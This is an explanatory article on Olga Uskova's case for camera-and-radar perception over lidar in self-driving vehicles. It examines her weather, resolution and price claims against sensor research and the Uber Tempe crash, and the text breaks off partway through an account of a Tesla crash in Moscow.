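# Olga Uskova's case for cameras and radar over lidar in self-driving vehicles

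## What does Olga Uskova argue about cameras, radar and lidar?

Olga Uskova, the founder of the Russian software company Cognitive Technologies, argues that self-driving vehicles should rely on video cameras and high-resolution radar. She thinks lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light, costs too much and works too poorly in bad weather to be the basis of a mass-market system.

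Between 2018 and 2020, Olga Uskova argued for using cameras and radar instead of lidar for perception, the part of a self-driving system that detects and identifies what is around the vehicle. By her own account, most other developers used lidar at the time. She also had her own radar to sell.

### How the three sensors work

A camera records brightness and colour on a grid of pixels, so it is the only one of the three sensors that can show the colour of a traffic light or the text on a sign. A single camera does not measure distance, so software has to estimate it, for instance from an object's apparent size or from how the picture changes as the car moves. The estimate becomes less accurate with range. Low sun can also wash out the picture, and darkness or thick fog can hide most of the scene. Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, used this weakness to argue for lidar in 2025, saying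 that it still works where a camera "will be completely blinded", as quoted in Mezha's *LiDAR is still important*.

Radar sends out radio waves and detects their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to an object, and the change in its frequency, the Doppler shift, gives the speed at which the object is approaching or receding. At 77 gigahertz, a typical frequency for car radar, a vehicle closing at 30 metres per second shifts the echo by about 15 kilohertz. Waves of this length, about 4 millimetres, pass through fog and dust with little loss. Radar is weaker at measuring direction. Its angular resolution, the smallest angle at which it can tell two objects apart, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. An antenna 10 centimetres wide therefore has a resolution of a little over two degrees, which is almost 4 metres at a distance of 100 metres, so two people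 standing side by side there can merge into one echo. The ground, fences, signs and bridges also send back echoes. According to Robohub's *Robocar recap*, designers of early car radars filtered out this clutter by using Doppler speed to discard anything that was not moving, including stalled cars. 4D imaging radar is meant to improve on this by measuring distance, horizontal angle, vertical angle and speed finely enough to suggest an object's shape.

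A lidar fires laser pulses and times their return. The distance to an object is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light, so a pulse takes about 0.67 microseconds to reach an object 100 metres away and return. The beam is very narrow, so the direction of each return is precise as well. Many thousands of returns form a three-dimensional set of points that roughly shows the outline of a pedestrian. Lidar works in the dark, but it gives no colour, and most designs do not measure speed directly. Raindrops, snowflakes and dust scatter the light, which shortens the range and adds false points. The units of the 2010s were also expensive, and many had a spinning head.

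Because each sensor measures something badly, developers combine data from several kinds of sensor into one picture of the road, a method called sensor fusion. Others besides Uskova wanted to do this without lidar. UC San Diego's *Upgraded Radar Can Enable Self-Driving Cars to See Clearly* (2020) described a way to recover the shape and size of objects from existing radar sensors, which engineers tested at night and in fog. Bharadia, a member of the team, said that radars are cheap, so "we don't need to use expensive LiDARs". But he also said in Gardner Business Media's *Can radar eliminate the need for lidar* that radar alone cannot show a car's colour, make or model, and the team was working with Toyota to add cameras.

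### Her stake in radar

Cognitive Technologies began in 1993 with software that recognizes characters in scanned text and moved into autonomous driving in 2014, according to Love's Daily Dot profile of Uskova, *Can this affordable radar system finally make driverless cars a thing?* (2019). In November 2019, the company and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, announced an agreement to create Cognitive Pilot, a separate self-driving technology business. Sberbank took 30% and the founders and management of Cognitive Technologies 70%, according to TASS's *Market for unmanned cars will form at least another 10 years*. Uskova became chief executive and told TASS in April 2020 that the venture might be worth $4 billion by 2023.

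Cognitive Pilot lists designing and producing radar sensors among its specialities, so Uskova was describing her own product when she told journalists that radar could replace lidar. The performance figures in the interviews come from her or her companies.

### The record, 2018 to 2020

In an early January 2018 interview in Brown's *Russia's Biggest Self-Driving Car Project is About to Make Its CES Debut*, Uskova presented a technique called Low Level Data Fusion as the company's theme for the year. She said that cameras recognise objects correctly in 80% of cases and that radar data raise that to 99% or higher. She expected fusion alone to cut the accident rate of autonomous vehicles by up to 25%, and she did not mention lidar.

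Lidar entered Uskova's argument in November 2018, when Cognitive Technologies announced the first prototype of its Cognitive Imaging Radar. RUSSOFT's *A Russian company claims to create world's first 4D radar* (2018) quotes her calling the radar a "third eye" for the driverless vehicle. In her longest statement, in Fierce Electronics' *Imaging Radar Detects Objects Up To 300 Meters Away*, she said that it detects the shape of objects as well as their position and speed, "just like a video camera does", in any weather and with an accuracy of over 97.7%. She did not explain what counted as a detection. The company's product page, Cognitive Pilot's *Cognitive Imaging 4D Radar*, gives the accuracy as "up to 97.7%", which makes that figure a maximum rather than a minimum.

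The strongest criticism of lidar in the launch coverage comes from Fierce Electronics' own text rather than Uskova's quotations. It says that lidar loses much of its performance in rain, snow, fog and dust and usually costs about as much as the whole vehicle, which ruled out industrial use for the time being. The passage directly follows a paragraph of company claims and may well be the company's own wording. RUSSOFT says much more mildly that rain, snow or dust clouds "can affect" lidar. RUSSOFT gave the radar's range as 180 to 200 metres in November 2018, but by February 2019 Cognitive Technologies was claiming 300 metres in ITS International's *Cognitive Technologies launches 4D Radar for self-driving cars* (2019).

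The Daily Dot profile, also from 2019, likewise mixes Love's own points with claims from Uskova and the company. Love summarized the system as "video camera, radar, and software." The company supplied the cost comparison, which put Google's lidar at up to $75,000 per car and the radar at a few hundred dollars. Love took another argument from a blog post by Comet Labs Research: a lidar that rotates ten times a second leaves gaps between scans in which a car at 60 miles per hour travels 8.8 feet. This argument is not very strong, because a camera at 30 frames a second also has gaps, each a third as long. Love also raised the question of whether Google was wrong about lidar. Uskova's own comments on the radar were about production volume. She said she expected to make 4 to 4.5 million units a year by 2022 and had a pre-order for 200,000 from a carmaker she declined to name.

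Uskova's most direct statement on lidar is in Cognitive Pilot's *Cognitive boss on AV safety*, an undated interview. It probably dates from late 2019 or early 2020, because she mentions the 2019 rollout of autonomous harvesters and recent work for the Korean parts maker Hyundai Mobis, a partnership that Asia Times places in September 2019. She said Cognitive uses data from cameras and radars, without the lidar that most others use: "I know it's not the easiest way, but this is our choice." She offered carmakers Cognitive's radar at $130 apiece as an alternative to lidar, and listed "magical cheap Lidars that will work in any weather" among the industry's empty talk.

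In April 2020 Cognitive Pilot announced a second sensor, which Demaitre covered in *Cognitive Mini Radar developed for autonomous vehicles and robots* (2020). That September, Uskova told RIA Tomsk in *Maternity for robots* (2020) that the company's Tomsk department had created a "unique" 4D radar that registers shape in any weather. She also said that sensors had gone from being a defence business to a mass market.

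### Four arguments

Taken together, these statements make four arguments, and they are not equally hers.

The company argues that a vehicle has to work in the weather people drive in, and that lidar gets worse in rain, snow and dust, while the company's radar, according to its product page, "is free from such limitations". Uskova herself said many times that radar works in bad weather, but sheraised lidar's problems with weather only in her jibe about magical lidars. A weakness in the argument is that snow and fog also degrade the cameras, the other half of her system, so on the worst days the vehicle has to rely mostly on radar.

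Uskova was bluntest about price. Her clearest example was Agrodroid, a device that steers farm machinery. In *The unmanned system is more predictable and safer*, an interview with Realnoe Vremya apparently from 2018, she said it cost only $3,000 because it "uses one camera, it doesn't need either radars or lidars". For cars, she compared a lidar at tens of thousands of dollars with a radar at a few hundred, later $130. This argument rests on prices at the time and weakens as lidar gets cheaper.

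Uskova's third argument, that one radar can measure both shape and speed, matters most, because even a cheap, weatherproof sensor can't replace lidar if it can't tell a bridge from a truck. Uskova conceded that ordinary car radar has this problem. It scans in a single plane, so it can barely distinguish a car from a pedestrian, or a person from the fence behind them. According to the company, its radar also steers the beam vertically, with no moving parts, and obtains all the spatial coordinates in one cycle of sending and receiving. It also uses synthetic-aperture processing, which combines echoes collected as the vehicle moves to produce a map detailed enough to show kerbs and potholes. If all this works as described, lidar loses its main advantage, while radar still measures speed directly. But a unit the size of two iPhones may not have the angular resolution this requires.

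Uskova also points to the roads. "We don't have the luxury of California roads", she told The Guardian, a remark reprinted in Jalopnik's *Testing Autonomous Cars In Russia Will Be Hell*. The Drive's *Moscow Is Not the Ideal Place to Develop Self-Driving Cars* relayed a stronger version, that cars from less harsh places cannot function in Moscow. She told Brown that Google was doing fine in dry and sunny California and that her company had the technology for "the remaining 98 percent of the world's roads". She was still making the comparison to Asia Times in the spring of 2020. Road conditions are a sensible reason to test in Moscow but a weaker reason to avoid lidar, since missing lane markings are mainly a problem for cameras, and a lidar measures the shape of a road whether or not it has markings. Snowfall does count against lidar, but that is part of her argument about weather.

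### How camera and radar divide the work

In the system that Love describes, software identifies objects in the camera's picture, while the radar supplies their exact position and speed. Uskova advertised how early the system combines the two data streams. In many fusion systems, each sensor produces its own list of objects, and the software merges the lists afterwards. In Low Level Data Fusion, the software synchronises the measurements, converts them to a single coordinate system and passes the "raw" data to the recognition model. A faint trace in the picture and a faint echo from the same spot can then add up to a detection that neither would justify alone. Uskova described the same method for a self-driving Moscow tram in RailTech's *Russia tests its first self-driving tram*.

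Cognitive Pilot's standard example is a camera dazzled by low sun. In the company's *An autonomous driving system for cars*, the radar detects an obstacle ahead that the dazzled camera can't see. The software classifies the situation as problematic, and either requests more detail from the camera or decides based on the radar data.

Her figures of 80% and 99% mean that she expected radar data to correct 19 of the 20 objects in every 100 that the camera gets wrong. That is possible when the two sensors fail for unrelated reasons. Sun glare, for example, affects cameras but not radio waves. It is harder when the same object is hard for both sensors to detect, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, close to a metal fence.

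A second technique, the "virtual tunnel", concentrates the software's processing on a series of rectangular zones along the road ahead, instead of treating every part of the picture equally. In perspective the far rectangles look smaller than the near ones, so the series resembles a tunnel. Because road scenes are similar, whether the road is a motorway or a dirt track, the developers had the system search for the most basic properties of a roadway, which lets it find the road without painted lines or a map. The company says the method works on bends and slopes, at night and in winter. The company also has the software track small details, such as a shift in the tail lights or side mirror of the car in front, to predict where that car is about to go.

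### What place is left for lidar

Uskova's position is less absolute than it sounds in the interviews. The company's description of its fusion software lists "video cameras, radar and lidar units, etc." as sources of data, so a customer who wanted lidar could presumably connect it. She ranked the camera first, then radar where the camera is not enough, and lidar last, if at all. Her products fit that order, with more sensors for more difficult surroundings but no lidar. The farm device had one camera, while for the Moscow tram, which shares streets with cars and pedestrians, she spoke of 10 to 20 cameras and as many as 10 radars.

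There is no sign that Uskova changed her mind after 2020, but also little sign that she returned to the subject. Her RIA Tomsk interview of September 2020 appears to be her last dated public statement about the merits of radar. Two years later, the farm system still used a single video camera, while foreign competitors used laser scanners to follow the edge of the crop, according to a case study of the company from Moscow's Higher School of Economics (Крутова, 2022, *Внедрение технологий ИИ и машинного обучения для создания системы точного земледелия*). In October 2026 Uskova, still president of Cognitive Technologies, complained to Russian state television that Russia had fallen behind in putting AI to use on a large scale (Теляшев, 2026, *Глава Cognitive Technologies*).

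## Do her arguments about weather, detail and price hold up?

Uskova's weather argument is partly right. Fog degrades radar much less than lidar, but in recent tests on real roads lidar still found more cars overall, and adding it to a camera and a radar helped even in snow. Measuring height helps radar tell a bridge from a truck, although radar's picture is far coarser than a camera's. Her price argument was strong in 2019 but is much weaker now.

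### Weather

How much a water droplet scatters a wave depends mainly on the droplet's size relative to the wavelength. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), a simulated driving dataset, puts fog droplets at about 1 to 40 micrometres. Radar at 77 gigahertz has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, a hundred times the size of the largest droplets, so it loses almost no energy in fog. Lidar uses light of 0.9 or 1.55 micrometres, about the size of the smallest droplets, so fog scatters it strongly.

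The light also has to cross the fog twice, so the power that comes back falls as e^(−2αR), where R is the distance and α measures how thick the fog is. At α = 0.06 per metre, when a person can see about 50 metres, a lidar gets back 5% of its clear-air echo from an object 25 metres away and only 0.25% from one at 50 metres. Droplets close to the sensor can also return more light than the object behind them, creating a false point in mid-air. *Reading the Fog* (Lee, 2026) estimates from two recordings of real heavy fog that lidar could detect objects only to about 17 to 19 metres. That fog was extreme, since by the same formula a person would have seen about 14 metres. With a detection range of 18 metres and one second to react, a car has to slow to about 33 km/h to be able to stop in time on a wet road.

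Rain interferes with radar more than dry snow does, because raindrops are millimetres across, close to radar's wavelength. Dry snowflakes can be as large, but they are mostly air, and ice absorbs radio waves only weakly. Both raindrops and snowflakes block laser light.

Uskova has said that bad weather cuts radar's range from 150–200 metres to 100. In *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026) pointed radars, lidars and cameras at fixed targets up to 250 metres away for just over two years, while instruments recorded the weather. On one day with heavy rain, the radar echo weakened by about 0.157 decibels for every millimetre of rain per hour. Radar echoes fall with the fourth power of distance, so Uskova's drop in range means a loss of 7 decibels from 150 metres or 12 from 200. At the measured rate, losses that large would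 take 45 to 77 millimetres of rain an hour, which is a cloudburst. The rate comes from a single day and would differ for targets at other distances, but her figure looks plausible for very heavy rain and too low for ordinary rain. It also contradicts her company's claim that the radar is free from lidar's limitations in bad weather.

A range of 100 metres is also too short for driving at 100 km/h on a wet or snowy road. Braking from that speed takes about 79 metres at a friction coefficient of 0.5, typical of a wet road, and about 197 metres at 0.2, typical of packed snow. One second of reaction time adds 28 metres, so the car could not stop within 100 metres on either surface. On the snow, it would have to slow to about 65 km/h to do so. That limit applies to any sensor with a range of 100 metres.

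Simulations tend to make radar look better than it is, because researchers often add fog to the lidar data and leave the radar data unchanged. Panwar and colleagues do this deliberately, reasoning that fog barely affects radar. Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues (2026), in *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera*, also modelled the degradation of lidar and found substantial gains when radar replaced lidar. But in the British test, the radar signal weakened throughout a foggy morning although visibility stayed about the same. Smith and colleagues attribute this to water collecting on the targets and the sensor.

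Data from real drives is therefore better evidence, and most of the research uses K-Radar, a dataset recorded in rain, fog, sleet and snow. In *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, Paek and Kong (2025) trained one network on cameras, lidar and 4D imaging radar together, then switched sensors off. The table gives average precision for ordinary cars. This score, out of 100, rises when a detector finds more of the labelled cars and falls when it raises false alarms.

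| Sensors in use | All weather | Normal | Sleet | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 47.3 | 40.7 | 45.9 | 56.5 |
| Lidar | 73.0 | 73.0 | 64.9 | 54.5 |
| Camera and radar | 52.7 | 49.1 | 46.0 | 57.2 |
| Camera and lidar | 76.4 | 78.3 | 64.2 | 57.1 |
| All three | 79.3 | 78.8 | 74.2 | 65.8 |

Uskova's combination, camera and radar, matches camera and lidar only in heavy snow. For buses and trucks in heavy snow it scores clearly higher, at 56.5 against 39.6. In every other column of the table it scores far lower. The comparison is somewhat unfair to her, since Paek and Kong concede that their camera software is weak, and the test area ends 72 metres ahead of the car, so the results don't reflect radar's long range.

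Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, tested her claim more directly by adding lidar to an existing camera-and-radar detector. The detector's score for locating cars in a top-down view rose from 41.5 to 66.4 over all weathers, from 66.3 to 87.1 in fog and from 40.4 to 49.1 in heavy snow. So lidar helped even in the conditions she complained about.

Other comparisons on K-Radar favour her more. A table in *RADE-Net* (2026) gives a camera-and-radar detector 63.1 in fog and the best camera-and-lidar detector 53.3. But the two detectors also use different software, which matters a lot. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), a review by Peng, Tang and colleagues with co-authors at the radar-chip maker Infineon, includes scores for heavy snow. The K-Radar team's own radar detector scores 44.5, compared with 29.7 for a lidar detector published in 2019 and 52.6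 for one from 2023, so someone who tested lidar in snow with 2019 software could reasonably have agreed with Uskova.

Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, ran five lidar detectors on two sets of winter drives and found that they did better as the snowfall got heavier, which nobody in this argument seems to have expected. Snow in the air did do harm, since filtering it out of the data from the snowier set raised scores by 6.72% on average. But cars in heavier snow returned more laser points, perhaps because a coat of snow reflects light in all directions, while bare paint and glass act more like mirrors.

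The gap is narrower in rain. *4DRaL* (2026) covers a different task, recognising a place the vehicle has visited before. Lidar was right 94.4% of the time on a night run and 87.7% in heavy rain, while 4D radar stayed at about 88%. Lidar lost its lead in heavy rain but was still about as accurate as radar.

The camera is the weakest part of Uskova's system in bad weather. In *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026), the camera's detection score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell to 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow, while radar's stayed above 0.44. A camera with an obscured view can also make a combined system less accurate. When Park and colleagues added a camera to one lidar-and-radar detector without a way to discount bad images, the detector's score fell from 38.8 to 25.4 in scenes where weather covered the whole picture.

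### Telling a bridge from a truck

An ordinary car radar does not measure height, so it can barely distinguish a bridge from a stopped truck straight ahead. Both approach at the car's own speed, as do signs, drain covers and the road itself. A car that braked for every such echo would be undriveable, so early designers routinely discarded all echoes from stationary objects.

Uskova was right about both the problem and the remedy. Measuring elevation helps radar distinguish a bridge from a truck because they sit at different vertical angles. If the underside of a bridge is 4.5 metres higher than the sensor, it appears 1.3 degrees above the horizontal at 200 metres, 2.6 degrees at 100 metres and 5.1 degrees at 50 metres, while the back of a truck stays near zero. Executives at Aptiv, a supplier of car radars, told Beecham (*Future of imaging radar*, 2024) that some motorway assistance functions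 need this separation to decide whether to brake.

Her comparison of the radar with a video camera is harder to support. The radar was about the size of two iPhones, so its antenna was probably about 14 centimetres wide. At 77 gigahertz, dividing the wavelength by that width (θ ≈ λ/D, in radians) gives a resolution of about 1.6 degrees, or 5.6 metres at a distance of 200 metres, which is wider than a traffic lane. A lidar that resolves 0.1 degrees can separate points 0.35 metres apart at the same distance. To match it, the radar would need an antenna more than 2 metres wide. Some lidars have coarser resolution, however. *Оценка возможностей 3D Flash Ladar технологии для использования в бортовых датчиках* (Старовойтов, Кондрашов и Игнатенко, 2025) gives 0.4 degrees for a scanning lidar and 1.9 degrees for a flash lidar, which lights up the whole scene with one pulse.

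Radar engineers can get finer resolution from a small unit by using several transmitters whose signals the receivers can tell apart. Each pair of transmitter and receiver then acts like one antenna element, so 12 transmitters and 12 receivers give 144 virtual elements. The virtual antenna can be up to twice as wide as the real one, which would improve the resolution of a 14-centimetre unit to about 0.8 degrees, or 2.8 metres at 200 metres. But a radar that also measures height has to spread some of those elements vertically, which leaves fewer for the horizontal direction.

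The specifications of the Cognitive Imaging Radar do not show how well it does this, because Cognitive Pilot claims high resolution without giving a figure in degrees. The company does list a band of 76 to 81 gigahertz, a range of up to 280–300 metres and a field of view of over 90–100 degrees horizontally and up to 15–20 degrees vertically. Its other answer, synthetic-aperture processing, works well for objects to the side, such as the kerbs in its examples. It helps very little with the truck straight ahead, because the truck's direction hardly changes as the car drives towards it.

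Learned processing narrows the gap further. Conventional radar software throws away weak echoes and passes on a sparse set of points, while newer networks can read the full grid of echo strengths and learn what pattern a car usually makes. The network infers a shape the radar has not fully measured, so it may still get an unusual obstacle wrong. Height remains difficult. In Paek and Kong's stricter test, the radar-only detector scores 36.0 when it only has to place cars correctly on a map and 14.1 when the height of the box has to fit too. Lidar's score also drops, from 66.3 to 37.8, but by a smaller proportion.

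The objection in the Daily Dot profile that a car at 60 miles per hour travels 8.8 feet between lidar scans came from Comet Labs, not Uskova. It applies to any sensor that works in frames, including radar, and the gap is a delay of a tenth of a second, not a blind patch of road. An obstacle first visible 100 metres ahead appears in about 37 scans before the car reaches it, and waiting for one more scan adds 2.7 metres to a braking distance of about 73 metres on a wet road. In the same passage, which Love quoted, Comet Labs also complained that lidar has a range of less than 400 feet. By 2024 the Aptiv executives were quoting prices for lidars with a range of more than 250 metres, or about 820 feet.

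### What 97.7% would have to mean

Neither the interviews nor the product page defines the radar's claimed accuracy of 97.7% or describes how it was tested. The figure could be the share of objects the radar finds at all, the share it finds in each frame, or the share of its detections that are real. If the radar misses 2.3% of objects at random in each frame, it will miss the same object in three frames in a row only about once in 80,000 tries, which would be excellent, but if the 2.3% are objects it never finds, more frames do not help. A detection rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, because a radar that reported an obstacle everywhere would find every object. In her interview with Cognitive Pilot, Uskova said the figure held "even in the worst possible weather", but she did not say how bad that weather was.

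In the same interview she said that a Level 4 system, which drives itself within set conditions, has to see and understand the scene with 99.99% accuracy. If both figures are detection rates, her radar misses 2.3% of objects, which is 230 times the 0.01% allowed. The camera could then miss at most 0.43% of the objects the radar missed. In 2018 she put correct recognition by cameras at 80%. If the two sensors fail independently, a camera that misses 20% would leave 0.46% of objects undetected by either sensor, or 46 times the limit.

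Cameras and radar probably don't fail independently anyway. In the British test, rain and fog degraded radar, lidar and cameras, and all three took time to recover after heavy rain, probably because water stayed on the sensor windows and the targets. Some objects, such as a child stepping out from behind a van, are hard for both cameras and radar to detect for other reasons. Uskova's method of fusion also relies on a single recognition model, so an error in that model affects both sensors.

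Even infrequent bad weather could invalidate her calculation. If weather blinded the camera for 1% of driving time, the camera then missed nine objects in ten, and the radar still detected 97.7%, those periods alone would leave about 0.02% of all objects undetected, twice what she allows for the whole year. At the British site, mist or fog cut visibility below 1,000 metres for 206 hours, also about 1% of the time, although much of it was probably too thin to blind a camera.

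### Price

Uskova and her company quoted prices of up to $75,000 for a lidar system and eventually $130 for the radar. At those prices, one lidar system cost as much as 577 radars, and no carmaker could have put it in an ordinary car.

Lidar has become cheap since then. The Chinese manufacturer Hesai shipped 1,620,406 lidars in 2025 on revenue of $432.9 million, according to its results as reprinted by Quiver Quantitative (2026). That is about $267 per lidar for the year and $227 in the last quarter. These are averages, not list prices, and include cheaper units for products such as robotic lawn mowers. The Aptiv executives gave Beecham more useful figures in 2024: $500 to $650 for a lidar with a range of more than 250 metres, and close to $200 for one limited to 180 metres. The expensive units of the 2010s also covered 360 degrees, so a car may need several of the new ones for the same view.

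Hesai says it has moved into cars that sell for under 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, and plans to be able to make more than 4 million lidars a year in 2026. Uskova had expected her radar to reach about that volume by 2022.

The radar price is harder to update. When Beecham asked how imaging radar compares with lidar on cost, the Aptiv executives quoted lidar prices and gave none for radar. Uskova's $130 was a seller's offer. Her smaller Mini Radar was cheaper, at "several tens of dollars" according to Demaitre, but it only reaches 100 metres and mainly monitors the area around the vehicle. If a radar as good as she described sells for $130, it costs about half as much as Hesai's average lidar. Saving $137 per sensor still matters to someone building a $14,000 car, but it no longer justifies ruling lidar out. Lidar also needs more power and computing, according to the Aptiv executives, which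 adds to its cost.

Her jibe about cheap lidars that work in any weather has held up better than her price comparison. According to the review *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, lidars that use 1,550-nanometre light work better in fog but need more expensive detectors, while the cheaper 905-nanometre lidars lose much of their range.

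## What has she said about rivals and crashes, and what did the crashes show?

Uskova has claimed to lead the world in perception and has said that Yandex, like Uber, plays "on a different field" from her company. She has also said that fatal crashes made the industry take safety seriously, but she named none, and there is no sign that she has commented publicly on a particular one. Neither the Uber crash in Tempe nor the Tesla crash in Moscow shows whether cars need lidar. In Tempe, radar and lidar both detected the pedestrian in time, but Uber's software wrongly predicted the pedestrian's path. The Moscow car had cameras and radar but no lidar, and most of what is known about that crash comes from its driver.

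### Her remarks on rivals

In Realnoe Vremya's 2017 interview *Olga Uskova*, the interviewer asked Uskova whether the United States was ahead in robotics. She said she found the German engineers more interesting. In America, she said, the excitement came from financial institutions, which used loud statements to raise the value of start-ups "without any momentum or confirmed technological innovation". She thought so many "fakes" with big money behind them might slow the Americans down. She named no company and did not mention sensors. She was just as critical of Russia, saying that robotics there had spent five years on demonstrations for managers and the publicity around them.

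Her own claims from the following years were not well confirmed either. Big Think, in an undated article from before the end of 2019, asked what set her system apart from those of Uber, Ford and Waymo, Google's self-driving company. She replied that "at the moment, we are the best in the world" at perceiving road scenes, and cited 19 patents and inventions, $22 million of investment and experience in severe weather. None of these compares her system's perception with a rival's. She gave one measure of performance: the system could recognise an average-sized animal up to 30 metres away. On a wet road, with one second to react, a car can stop within that distance only at speeds below about 47 km/h. In her interview with Cognitive Pilot, which is probably later, she claimed a place "among the top three world leaders" in self-driving systems, based on technical results she did not identify.

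In the same interview, Uskova was asked whether her work overlapped with that of Yandex, the Russian internet company. She said that Yandex was running a self-driving taxi project, while Cognitive made driving systems for every kind of ground transport. She saw no more overlap with Yandex than with Uber, and said she would be happy to support Yandex if it decided to do something "really 'industrial'".

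The two companies' fields overlapped more than Uskova acknowledged, although a taxi service and a supplier of systems for harvesters and locomotives have different customers. Earlier in the interview, she had mentioned a fleet of self-driving taxis for a big city among her own company's projects, and said that all of these projects involved "industrial use" of Level 4 automation. Yandex has kept working on taxis. By November 2026, passengers in two Moscow districts had taken more than 1,000 rides in its robotaxis since the test launch, according to Ведомости's *Жители Люблино и Марьино совершили более 1000 поездок на роботакси* (2026).

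Uskova seems to have said little about Waymo beyond comparing Google's sunny Californian roads with Moscow's. She appears to have made no public comment on Tesla.

### Her remark on fatal crashes

Uskova told Cognitive Pilot that the world had "shaken off the hype foam" from self-driving cars. After several fatal crashes, she said, people had realised that "the denominator is human life, and not just big money", and companies had started looking at accuracy and safety. Two sentences later, she mocked "magical cheap Lidars". She did not say that lidar had caused any of the crashes, but a reader could easily get that impression.

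The Moscow crash killed nobody, so she can't have meant that one. She may have meant the Tempe crash, the best-known death involving a self-driving test car, but that is a guess. Tempe is still useful for testing her remark, because the car carried cameras, radar and lidar, and investigators obtained its data.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The road was dry and had street lighting. The car had a lidar on the roof with a range of over 100 metres, eight radars that could reach 180 metres, and eleven cameras.

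The table shows how the system interpreted the pedestrian as the car approached at about 44 mph. The distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds are the NTSB's, and the others are estimates from the recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Metres from impact | Sensor credited | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 | Radar | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 100 | Lidar | Unknown object | Stationary |
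| 4.2 | 80 | Lidar | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 74 | Lidar | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 51 | Lidar | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 49 | Lidar | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 47 | Lidar | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 28 | Lidar | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
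| 1.2 | 22 | Lidar | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Radar detected the pedestrian first, by 0.4 seconds or about 8 metres of travel, but classified her as a vehicle. Lidar detected her at roughly the limit of its stated range, so radar's longer range may explain the difference. All later classifications are attributed to lidar, and none was "pedestrian". The radars and cameras may still have been detecting her, because the system combined all three kinds of sensor and gave some priority when tracking an object. The record therefore does not show how well each would have done alone. The system reported no sensor failures during the trip.

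Radar also gave an immediate estimate of her speed, while the system could not determine any speed from the first lidar detection. Uskova claims this advantage for radar, but it was of little use here because the woman was walking across the road, and the Doppler shift does not measure sideways motion. If she was walking at 1.5 metres per second, only about 0.1 metres per second of that was towards the car, which was itself approaching at 20 metres per second. Whichever sensor it used, the software had to compare her successive positions to work out that she was crossing.

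Uber's software discarded those positions each time it changed her classification, then predicted her path from what objects of the new class usually do. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. The design also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The system therefore tracked her until the crash but did not predict that she would walk in front of the car until she was almost there.

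Uber's system identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second delay in such situations because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The system gave the operator no warning during that second. After the delay, Uber allowed the system to brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision, not just make it less severe.

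Uber also capped the car's deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed. The brakes therefore needed 1.4 seconds to reach that maximum, longer than the time left before impact. Police found that the car could physically brake at about 9 metres per second squared. If it had done so from the moment the system detected the emergency, with 0.2 seconds for the brakes to take hold, it would have hit her at roughly 15 mph instead of 39.

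Uber relied on the human operator to cover these gaps. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. It did not list the choice of sensors. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the system's first detection.

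Uskova could still point to what the investigation found about the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking system, which used a camera and radar but no lidar. Uber had switched it off during self-driving tests. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and found that, with the system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the system was designed to handle pedestrians only at speeds of up to 43 mph, about as fast as the car was going. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

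This is reasonably good evidence that the car didn't need lidar to prevent this death, but not that lidar was at fault. Uber also ran a simulation, using software from six months after the crash. That software recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres, predicted that she would cross and braked more than four seconds before the original impact. Either combination of sensors could probably have prevented the crash if the software had used the data properly.

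The investigation also found that Uber had switched off Volvo's system partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals. Uber later moved its own radars to a different frequency.

The Tempe crash is not evidence for or against Uskova's weather argument, because the night was dry. Uber did not allow self-driving tests there in heavy rain or snow. That fits her complaint that American companies test in easy conditions, but the NTSB does not say whether Uber set this limit because of lidar.

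Uber's response to the crash fits her broader claim that deaths pushed companies towards safety. The company stopped public testing the next day and resumed nine months later at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep a record of where an object had been. The NTSB's list of changes does not include replacing lidar with another sensor.

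### The Tesla crash in Moscow

On the evening of 10 August 2019, a Tesla Model 3 hit a tow truck parked on the Moscow ring road and burned down to its metal frame. According to Reuters, the driver, Alexei Tretyakov, who headed an investment company, broke a leg, and his two children were bruised. He said he had been driving at about 100 km/h, the speed limit, and had not noticed the truck beside the safety fence between the two directions of traffic.

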